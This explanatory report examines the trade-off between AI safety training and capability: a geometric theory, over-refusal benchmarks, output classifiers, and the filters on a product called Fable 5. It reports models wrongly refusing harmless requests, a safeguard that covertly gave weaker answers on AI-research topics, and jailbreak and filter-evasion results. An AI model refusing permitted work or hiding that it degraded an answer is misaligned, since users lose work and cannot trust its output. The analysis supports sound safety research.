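Young explains geometrically when remedies like these can work. A model's internal state at a given layer is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that "safer" is one direction in this space and that a capability such as maths is another. Safety training moves the state by a distance of at most $B$. The capability change $C$ is how far the state moves in the capability direction, and the safety gain $S$ is how far it moves in the safety direction.

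If the angle between the two directions is $a$, the largest possible safety gain is

$$S = C\cos a + \sin a\,\sqrt{B^2 - C^2}$$

The first term is the safety that comes with the capability change. The square root is the distance still available at right angles to the capability direction, and $\sin a$ is the fraction of that distance that increases safety.

Suppose that the directions partly oppose each other, with $a$ = 120° and $B$ = 1:

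| Capability change | Largest safety gain | Safety bought by the last 0.1 of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | – |
| −0.1 | 0.912 | 0.046 |
| −0.2 | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| −0.3 | 0.976 | 0.028 |
| −0.4 | 0.994 | 0.018 |
| −0.5 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

About 87% of the possible safety gain is available without losing any capability. After that, each further loss of capability adds less safety, and the last 0.1 adds about a seventh as much as the first. If real models behave like this, a developer should be much more willing to accept the first small loss than the last one. Beyond −0.5 the total safety gain falls, so those points aren't on the Pareto frontier, although Young's definition of the frontier includes them.

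The formula also suggests why projection might work better than averaging. A model halfway between the original and the safest version loses 0.25 in capability and gains 0.5 in safety. The best possible safety gain for the same loss is 0.96.

#### Where the theory goes wrong

At $a$ = 0 the two directions are the same, and the formula reduces to $S = C$. Safety and capability then rise together, so the developer does not have to give up one to gain the other. Young nevertheless calls this case an unavoidable trade-off, and writes that in this "entangled regime" any safety gain brings a nearly equal loss of capability. That description fits the opposite case, $a$ = 180°, where $S = -C$.

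The same mistake affects Young's proposed measure, the *tax rate*. For a single capability, the tax rate is $\cos^2 a$, and squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a tax rate of 0.25, but training for maximum safety would raise capability by 0.5 at 60° and lower it by 0.5 at 120°. Young's proposed test ranks tasks by tax rate to predict which will decline most, so it would predict the largest declines for some of the tasks that improve most. Using $\cos a$ without squaring it would fix this.

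Holding a capability fixed during training can't make new outcomes possible, although it might help a training process that would otherwise have missed the best one. Another of Young's results seems to conflict with this, because it implies that when two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability fixed makes it easier to reach both. Suppose the goals are at right angles, and their overlaps with the capability direction are 0.5 and −0.5. Without any restriction, training can achieve a gain of 0.71 on both goals. With the capability held fixed, Young's formula gives 0.82, but that is a fraction of the most each goal could still gain by itself, which the restriction has lowered to 0.87. The actual gain is 0.82 × 0.87, or 0.71, the same as without the restriction.

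Young also compares the theory with earlier experiments, but presents the comparisons "not as evidence", because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them equally well. Some don't fit very well. NSPO, for example, blocks movement in the capability directions, so the theory predicts no capability loss at any tax rate. A high tax rate would instead reduce the gain in safety. The small capability losses under NSPO therefore don't support Young's inference that the tax rate is low in current models.

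In the theory, averaging also shrinks the safety gain and the capability loss by the same share. In the Llama experiment, it kept 62% of the gain on StrongReject but only 22% of the loss on IFEval. This doesn't refute the theory, because benchmark scores needn't change in proportion to movements inside the model, but it means a developer can't read $C$ as a number of benchmark points. The damage LoRA did in the same experiment is harder to reconcile with Young's estimate that a typical LoRA update disturbs each capability by about 0.2%. That estimate assumes the update has no particular tendency to overlap with the capabilities, but the update in this experiment apparently did.

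#### Which losses might be unavoidable

The theory's distinction between two sources of overlap may be its most useful part for judging a loss. One source is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If their directions are random, each unrelated capability adds about $1/d$ to the tax rate in a model with $d$ dimensions. A hundred such capabilities in a model with 4,096 dimensions would add about 2.4 percentage points, and doubling the dimensions would halve that.

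Other overlaps come from the subject itself. Much of the chemistry a student needs would also help someone make a dangerous compound, and the skills used in persuasive writing can also be used to manipulate people. Young predicts that losses in arithmetic and translation will shrink as models grow, while losses in chemistry and persuasive writing will level off above zero. A developer could test this by measuring the loss on each task across a family of models of different sizes.

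If the prediction holds, a lasting loss in arithmetic would suggest that a better method exists, while a lasting loss in chemistry might already be close to the smallest achievable. However, the theory describes only small changes and average behaviour. Young expects safety against deliberate attacks to require a larger loss of capability than the theory implies.

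## Wrongful refusals and rerouted requests in deployed products

The remedies so far all change the model itself, but a company can instead put filters around it, so that some requests never get the model's own answer. The model's maths and coding scores then barely change, because maths problems rarely trigger a filter, but a nurse who asks about a lab result may get an answer from an older model. Fable 5 nearly matched the less restricted Mythos 5 on software engineering and computer use, while its filters rerouted most biology questions.

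To measure this kind of loss, testers count *wrongful refusals* (also called over-refusals), in which a product declines or blocks a harmless request.

### Tests that pair harmful and harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests, so testers need harmless ones as well. Röttger and colleagues built an early test of this kind, *XSTest*, in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 similar prompts that really are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers the answers of 81 models and lists the test as saturated, so a good score is now weak evidence that a model isn't overcautious. The larger *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious.

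Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests training data, used stricter pairing in FORTRESS. Experts wrote more than 1,000 prompts seeking help with weapons, terrorism or crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, while the harmless one asks for a history of that crime.

Each harmful prompt also comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains usable details. Three language models act as judges, and the risk score is the average share of questions that get a majority "yes". A fourth model decides which of the harmless requests the tested model refused. These are some of the results in Scale AI's *Fortress*, where lower is better in both columns:

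| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused seven times as many harmless requests as Claude Opus 4 and still gave riskier answers, so its extra refusals did not come with greater safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as o3, and its risk score was 3 points lower. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the two risk scores have margins of error of 2.3 and 2.7 points.

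Initial reductions in risk seem to add fewer wrongful refusals than later ones. From DeepSeek R1 to Claude Opus 4, the risk score falls by about 50 points and wrongful refusals rise by only 1.4. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the risk score falls by another 12 points and wrongful refusals rise by 19. These are different models from different companies, so the table doesn't show the frontier for any one of them, but the pattern resembles the diminishing returns in Young's theory.

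FORTRESS uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and all of its harmless prompts are on sensitive topics. Most people's questions are unlike these prompts. A model that refuses 21% of the time on FORTRESS could refuse far less than 1% of the time in ordinary use, but only the company that runs the product can measure the rate in ordinary use.

### Judging the answer as well as the request

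A model that has learned only to comply or refuse must sort requests into two groups, which works badly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or an arsonist. OpenAI's *safe completions*, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, move the judgement to the answer. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

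$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose somebody asks how much energy it takes to ignite a certain firework mixture. An answer with exact figures and a circuit might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 (these scores are invented). A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle and points to the manufacturer's data sheet might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the partial answer.

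OpenAI's controlled experiment on dual-use requests supports the method, but the licensed firework technician who gets a partial answer still doesn't have the figure. FORTRESS's refusal check would probably count that answer as a success, so a very low refusal rate is weaker evidence of usefulness for a model that gives partial answers than for one that either answers fully or refuses.

### Classifiers around the model

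*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. They used a language model to generate many example conversations with allowed and blocked content, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the main model is still writing it.

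The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of synthetic *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of real traffic that the product refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant in Anthropic's sample. Running them took 23.7% more computing.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A lightweight check screens every exchange, partly using the main model's internal activity, and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and about 1% extra computing. At that rate, a million requests would lead to about 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

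Wrongful refusals and the amount of computing required both fell within a year, and Anthropic says protection did not get worse. A developer who had accepted the 2025 figures as necessary for this protection would have been mistaken.

Anthropic has since put the two-stage design into its products. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. A harmless request can therefore trigger a fallback because of a sentence in a document the user has never seen.

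### Claude Fable 5 and the wider filter

The 2025 and 2026 classifiers mainly targeted help with chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had much broader classifiers that covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that fallback to Opus 4.8 happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made the filters stricter than would be ideal.

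The new rate of almost 5% is about a hundred times the old rate of 0.05%. Part of the difference comes from the unit, since the old rate is a share of traffic and the new one is a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. Most of the rest probably comes from policy, because Anthropic set the classifiers to catch far more and they did not become less accurate.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a harmless question that the safeguards rerouted. The day after the launch, its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a reply from the older model. A day or so later, Fable 5 answered the same question. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, welcomed the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

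The effect of a fallback also depends on how customers access the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the user sees a notice. Software companies that connect to the model directly get only a reason for the refusal unless they have set up a fallback. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, a single flag moved the rest of the task to Opus 4.8, so a false alarm in the first minute of a long job would move much more of the work than one in the last minute.

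Heloir Yan argues in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the choice to report the rate per session matters. Suppose that a typical session has ten requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a filter. A 5% rate per session then means about 0.5% per request, so an automated job with 200 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback. Real flags cluster by topic, so this estimate overstates the problem for someone building an online shop and understates it for someone auditing a network. On Terminal-Bench, the filters interrupted a share of trials about four times the average Anthropic gave for sessions.

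#### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 had one more safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page document. When a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, for instance building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but worse, and would not tell the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original text, which Anthropic later replaced. It names three methods:

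- changing the user's prompt
- adding a direction to the model's internal activity, much as Li and colleagues did to make their "teacher" refuse
- training a small set of extra parameters

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It took this step because it didn't want to speed up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards.

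The protests started within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case of people who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical researchers build AI models too.

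Anthropic gave in the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a company statement saying that these requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

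Visible limits could plausibly cause more false alarms than hidden ones. When people see a notice that a filter has caught them, they can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears, so the company has to block a wider range of requests around whatever it wants to protect. A hidden filter is harder to learn to avoid, so secrecy may really have let Anthropic interfere with fewer requests.

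Even so, the critics had the better argument. A user who isn't told that an answer was weakened may build on it or conclude that the idea was bad, whereas a notice would let them turn to another product. Researchers who test models would also publish wrong results without knowing it. Early prototypes of the limits also caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic saw signs of distress alongside these failures, but says the version it launched didn't increase those signs.

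The share of requests a safeguard affects is evidently a poor guide to whether people will accept the loss. The safeguard that caused the loudest protest affected about 0.03% of traffic, while Anthropic kept another that affected up to 5% of sessions, despite complaints.

### How the rates changed after June

The first change, a new classifier, flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic added it after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

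Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also contains a strong argument against that extra loss. The company tested older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. If that's right, the new classifier did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, and its main benefit was getting the product back on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, though, and would have found it hard to refuse the government at that point.

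The same document describes the *safety margin*, a band of requests that Anthropic blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. (This differs from the margin in a non-inferiority test.) The band makes harmful requests less likely to slip through, and it means that jailbreaks first unlock harmless requests. Anthropic made the band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many of the wrongful refusals were therefore deliberate, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them unless Anthropic also narrowed the band.

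*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's August update to the classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests rerouted to the fallback model fell by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms and lab results, and Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said the product was not yet usable for professional biology research.

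Further reductions came with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Change in 2026 | Effect on fallbacks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Under 5% of sessions | – |
| New cybersecurity classifier, July | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Fable 5 at launch |
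| Biology update, August | About 85% fewer for biology | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer per session for cybersecurity | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer overall (60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology) | Fable 5.1 |

Compounding these reductions gives about 84% fewer cybersecurity fallbacks in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5, and about 91% fewer biology fallbacks. From a starting rate of 5%, that would bring the rate below 1% of sessions. This is only a rough estimate because the September figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the November figure covers early testing in three products, and the July classifier had raised the starting point by an unknown amount.

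Fewer fallbacks don't always mean a more accurate filter. Anthropic says in one place that Fable 5.1 produces 60% fewer false positives and in another that users will see about 60% fewer interventions, but interventions also include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not, so blocking those requests was correct under the old rules.

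The reductions in false alarms also don't mean much without the share of harmful requests that get through, because a company can always reduce false alarms by making its filter more lenient. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, and outside organisations tested those of Fable 5.1. But to show that the filter itself improved, a company would need to publish both rates on the same set of requests, as Scale AI does with its paired prompts.

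### Whether published scores include the fallbacks

Published benchmark scores mostly reflect these safeguards, but not always, and the rule varies by benchmark. Anthropic says that its scores for Fable 5 reflect the safeguards customers get, including fallback to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5 with fallback for its index. These scores describe what someone gets in Anthropic's apps. A software company that hasn't set up a fallback gets worse results, and the gap can be very large, as the two GPQA Diamond scores from Vals AI showed.

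In one table for Fable 5.1, Anthropic used two rules for scoring tasks that safeguards interrupted. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, these tasks scored zero. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the task and could still earn points. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, interrupted tasks scored zero for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1, so the rise from 17.1% to 31.4% reflects both a better model and more lenient scoring. Readers would need to know how many tasks were interrupted to separate the two effects, but Anthropic doesn't give that number there.

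Fable's own score is often missing where its filters matter most. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has one row for protein design and two for cybersecurity, and all three show scores for the restricted Mythos 5.2 instead. The page labels these scores clearly, but a buyer who reads down the column could easily credit Fable with abilities that its filters block.

We can estimate some of the missing scores from June. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. If the filters had sent every question to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have lost about 6 points. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to health professionals, Mythos 5 scored 66.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9%, so the loss could have reached 9 points. The real losses were probably smaller, since some questions would have passed the filters.

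The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the loss from rerouting:

$$\text{loss} = \text{share of tasks rerouted} \times (\text{score of the main model} - \text{score of the fallback model})$$

where both scores are for the rerouted tasks. Anthropic's announcements since June have mostly been about the first factor, and it has fallen a lot. The second may be growing. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the same model as in June, while the main model has improved twice. In September, the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the previous pair on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are different tests, so the increase may mean nothing, but fewer fallbacks don't guarantee a smaller loss.

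### Why nearly every flag can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes wrongful refusals unavoidable for any broad filter. Suppose that a product has 1,000,000 sessions, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the filter flags 5% of all sessions (only the 5% comes from a real product). It flags 50,000 sessions. Even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, the share of flags that are correct is at most

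$$\frac{100}{50{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

The other 49,900 flagged sessions are harmless, or 499 for every harmful one. If the filter flagged only 0.05% of sessions and still caught all 100 harmful ones, one flag in five would be correct.

A filter that is wrong 99.8% of the time sounds indefensible, but people accept similar odds from smoke alarms and airport scanners. What matters is how much each mistake costs and how much harm each correct flag prevents. Let $c$ be the cost of a wrongful flag, $p$ the chance that a harmful session would lead to a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and $H$ the cost of that catastrophe. With 499 wrongful flags for each correct one, the filter is worthwhile if

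$$p \times H > 499 \times c$$

Suppose a wrongful flag costs the user $1 in lost quality and annoyance, and an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion. If one harmful session in ten million would lead to such an epidemic, each correct flag prevents $100,000 of expected harm, while the 499 wrongful flags made for each correct one cost $499 in total. Anthropic defends its biology filter on these grounds. It concedes that false alarms frustrate legitimate users but says that misuse in this field could be catastrophic.

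The calculation is less favourable for the widest part of the filter. A narrower version might flag 1% of sessions and catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Widening it to 5% would add 40,000 flags and catch five more harmful sessions. That is about 8,000 wrongful flags, or $8,000, for each additional catch. At a chance of one in a billion per harmful session, a correct flag prevents $1,000 of expected harm. This exceeds the wide filter's average cost of $499 per catch, so the filter as a whole passes the test. But it is far less than the cost of each of the last five catches, so the developer should have stopped at the narrower version, where each catch costs about $104.

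This calculation shows which facts would change the answer, but it can't settle the matter because nobody knows $p$ to within a factor of a hundred. Only harm that the filter prevents should count, and an attacker who can get the same help from Opus 4.8 or a rival's model loses nothing when Fable refuses. This was true of Amazon's technique, if Anthropic's tests are right. An attacker may also reword the request and try again. The argument depends on the size of the catastrophe, so it is stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking, where the typical harm is smaller and defenders need the same tools.

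### Who bears the cost

An average rate doesn't show how the fallbacks are distributed among users. A rate of 5% of sessions could mean that everyone is interrupted once in twenty sessions, or that one user in twenty is interrupted every time. Fable 5 at launch was closer to the second case. A novelist or an accountant would hardly have noticed the filters, while a molecular biologist was paying for Fable 5 and mostly getting Opus 4.8. The $1 in the example is far too high for someone who asks what a protein is and gets a good answer from the older model, and far too low for a laboratory that can't use the product for its main work.

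Anthropic defends this by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for everyone, which it says would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax to avoid a longer time to deployment. The biologist could also still use Opus 4.8, and so was no worse off than the week before. But that is little comfort to people who watch other professions get a better tool, especially when everyone benefits from preventing an epidemic while the loss of capability falls mainly on them.

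The fairest remedy is probably to let such people through after checking who they are. Anthropic now has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give approved users the Mythos models with fewer restrictions. This replaces wrongful refusals with paperwork and waiting, and favours established institutions over students and independent researchers. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi had no way around the filter, however good her reasons.

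Wrongful refusals and rerouted requests can also hurt the company that makes the model. Joseph Perla, who founded a firm that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This gives Anthropic as good a reason to loosen a filter that works as to fix its false alarms, because customers notice every wrongful refusal and hardly ever see a harmful request that got through.

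## Setting a limit: the thresholds and decision rules in use

A company can learn from customer complaints after a release that it has removed too much capability. A developer who wants to set a limit before the release will find few to copy. Searches of 2025 and 2026 papers on safety training, and of AI companies' safety frameworks and system cards, found one general figure, the "2–5% MMLU regression" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and hardly any margins that safety researchers had set before testing. Other limits may exist in appendices or internal documents. Most stated margins come from work outside safety, such as 3 points for compressed coding models and 5 points for models that plan workflows.

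*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of bias in models that interpret images, tested cut-offs of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on two models and settled on 5%. Smaller cut-offs risked counting ordinary variation as damage, and larger ones missed moderate declines. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold for detecting a loss, but it doesn't establish how large a loss users can bear.

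According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies' published policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. When a model approaches a threshold, the company has to protect the model's parameters better and add safeguards to the product. A company can use these thresholds to decide when it needs a filter, but they don't limit how many harmless requests the filter may block.

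Anthropic measured a rate of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5, but that doesn't show what rate would have made the company delay the release. The launch settings were probably stricter than Anthropic was willing to keep for long, since it withdrew the hidden limits on AI research within two days of launch and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by August.

### What researchers call slight

When researchers state no limit, the best clue to what they tolerate is how they describe the losses they find. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) deals with a weakness of models whose parameters are public. A small share of such a model's *neurons*, the units inside its layers, is responsible for most of its refusals, and an attacker who finds these neurons can switch them off.

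The ABS-Align method first locates the neurons involved in refusals by comparing the model's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers while switching off more and more of those neurons, starting with the most important. This forces the model to learn to refuse using other neurons. After training, the method switches the original neurons back on.

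The safety gains were large. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak fell from 48% to 18%, and an attack that switches off safety neurons scored 0.11 out of 1 instead of 0.81. The effects on capability, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 0.00 | −3.67 | +0.60 | −0.09 |
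| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | +9.14 | +14.26 | +13.78 | +11.75 |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | −1.50 | +3.00 | +1.03 | −0.79 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | −1.77 | −0.37 | −3.15 | +0.69 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a text | −2.25 | +2.32 | −2.02 | −1.18 |

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe most of these changes as slight and the effect on general capabilities as negligible, but they give no confidence intervals. The 3.67-point drop amounts to 43 of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent and close to 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or more than 7 points. Comparing the answers question by question would probably narrow that range. The drop is also the worst of 20 results, so chance probably exaggerates it.

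Whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct passes depends on how the developer defines the limit. It fails a limit of 2 points on every benchmark because of its loss on ARC-Challenge. It easily passes the MMLU rule, since it lost only 0.37 points on MMLU. It also passes a limit on the average score, which rose by 3.1 points because of TruthfulQA. Of the four models, only Qwen-3-4B stays within 2 points on every benchmark.

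A model can also meet a limit on benchmark scores and still refuse many harmless prompts, which is the more important loss. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested a rival defence, Deep Refusal, on the same Llama model. The defended model scored higher than the undefended one on WinoGrande and HellaSwag but refused 48 of 100 harmless prompts, whereas the ABS-Align version refused one.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, claim safety gains at "virtually no cost to the model's core capabilities". They started from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 harmful prompts. The reward came from a second copy of the uncensored model, which judged each answer against 167 questions, such as whether the answer encourages illegal activity. The trained model beat the starting model by 4.09% on GSM8K and matched or beat it on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

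Dineen and colleagues give a spread over three runs for their safety results but no interval for the capability gains. Their baseline is also unusual, because it is a Meta model that had already been retrained to stop refusing. That retraining may have weakened its maths, so part of the gain could be recovery of lost ability. Their trained model was still far from safe, giving harmful answers to about 52% of the attacks in HarmBench.

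The method's main drawback is the extra work in development rather than lost performance. Training ran for 100 steps, each using 16 prompts with five answers per prompt. By the paper's formula, the judge had to answer 13,360 questions per step.

The next table compares the wording of eight papers from 2025 and 2026 with the largest drop in each paper's results. The standard errors are rough estimates that treat the before and after scores as independent.

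| Paper | How it describes the loss | Largest drop in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues (QA-LIGN) | Virtually no cost | None reported on three tests | No interval |
| Niu and colleagues (NSPO) | Mostly within 1% | 2.92, AlpacaEval | About 2.6 standard errors |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (ABS-Align) | Slight on most benchmarks | 3.67, ARC-Challenge | No interval; about 1.8 standard errors |
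| *SAVeR²* | Tax effectively eliminated | 6.03, LiveCodeBench | About 1.1 standard errors |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Minimal | 11, ARC Easy and PIQA | Training not repeated |
| Li and colleagues (SafeSteer) | Negligible | 11.6, MATH500 | About 4 standard errors |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | From undetectable to catastrophic | 30.16, a routing task | Eight training runs |
| Huang and colleagues (*Safety Tax*) | Unavoidable trade-off | 42.8, MATH500 | About 17 standard errors |

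*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* has the most careful wording of these. The researchers repeated the training eight times and measured performance on three tasks. They called an average loss of 0.55 on extracting information undetectable, a loss of 3.52 on writing in the data format JSON "small but genuine", and the loss of 30.16 on routing catastrophic. Routing had the largest loss in all eight runs. The three losses average 11.4, which isn't close to any of them.

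If words like "minimal" and "negligible" imply a limit, it is around 3 or 4 points on any one benchmark, about twice the 2-point drop that people commonly ignore in compressed models as a rule of thumb. But readers can't infer the size of a loss from these words, because researchers have also used them for drops of 11 points or more, once when describing an average and once when describing four models together.

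### How large a tax Leike would tolerate

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

These taxes are measured in computing power, so a 10% tax isn't the same as a 10-point drop on a benchmark. For the coding model that retries whenever a program fails its tests, 10% more computing power would make up for a fall in the success rate of each attempt from 90% to about 82%. This is a favourable case, because retries can't make up for every kind of loss.

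Leike's market figure depends on the assumption that competitors start with equally capable models. A company that is ahead can lose more capability and still compete. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21 points on SWE-bench Pro but by less than one on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic could have given up several points on SWE-bench Pro and stayed well ahead, but almost any further loss on Terminal-Bench would have put it behind. A single percentage for all tasks is therefore too crude even for a company that cares only about competition.

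His larger figure rests on a simple calculation. Automated alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, so the question is whether its developers can pay the total bill. Suppose that the research needed for each new AI system would cost 1% of what the system costs to develop. A tax of 1,000% raises this to

$$1\% \times (1 + 10) = 11\%$$

of the development cost, which a company could probably bear. The same calculation is much less comfortable for a hundredfold tax. It gives 101%, so the research would cost about as much as building the system.

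Leike also considers a case in which researchers need to find one lasting solution to the alignment problem. In that case, the tax matters only if it pushes the total cost above what humanity can raise in time. A hundredfold tax on a cheap project might be fine, while a twofold tax on a project that already needs most of the available money would make it unaffordable.

Both figures are informal judgements, and Leike doesn't present them as measurements. They do show that the acceptable loss depends on what the model is for, whereas a fixed limit such as 2–5% on MMLU is the same for every use.

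### Four rules applied to one choice

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer has a baseline model and two safer versions of it:

| Version | Benchmark score | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 90% |
| A | 79 | 94% |
| B | 75 | 99% |

Version B answers one harmful request in a hundred, compared with six for A and ten for the baseline, but it loses four more points than A.

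#### A fixed margin

With a margin of 2 points, the developer can accept A and has to reject B. This rule is easy to state in advance and for outsiders to check. Strictly, A's measured loss of 1 point isn't enough for it to pass, because a non-inferiority test also has to rule out a true loss of 2 points or more.

The rule doesn't depend on how much safety the developer gains. A version that lost 1 point and refused no more harmful requests than before would pass, while one that lost 2.1 points and refused every harmful request would fail. A margin therefore makes sense only for a method that has already shown a worthwhile safety gain.

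Losses can also build up. If the developer compares each release with the one before, five releases can each lose 1.9 points and pass, for a total loss of 9.5 points. Keeping the original model as the baseline prevents this, though an old baseline becomes easy to beat as models improve.

#### A safety floor

A developer could instead require the model to refuse at least 98% of harmful requests. Only B passes. The baseline fails too, so this rule could delay a release.

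A safety floor has the opposite weakness to a margin because it puts no limit on lost capability, so a model that refuses everything meets any floor. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard comes close to this kind of rule. It ranks models by risk score and shows the rate of wrongful refusals beside it in brackets, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks ahead of o3 despite making many more wrongful refusals.

A percentage also means little unless the developer names the test, because a developer can pass more easily by choosing easier prompts. The model that Dineen and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to about 19% of the prompts in six general safety tests but 52% of those in HarmBench, which includes more elaborate attacks.

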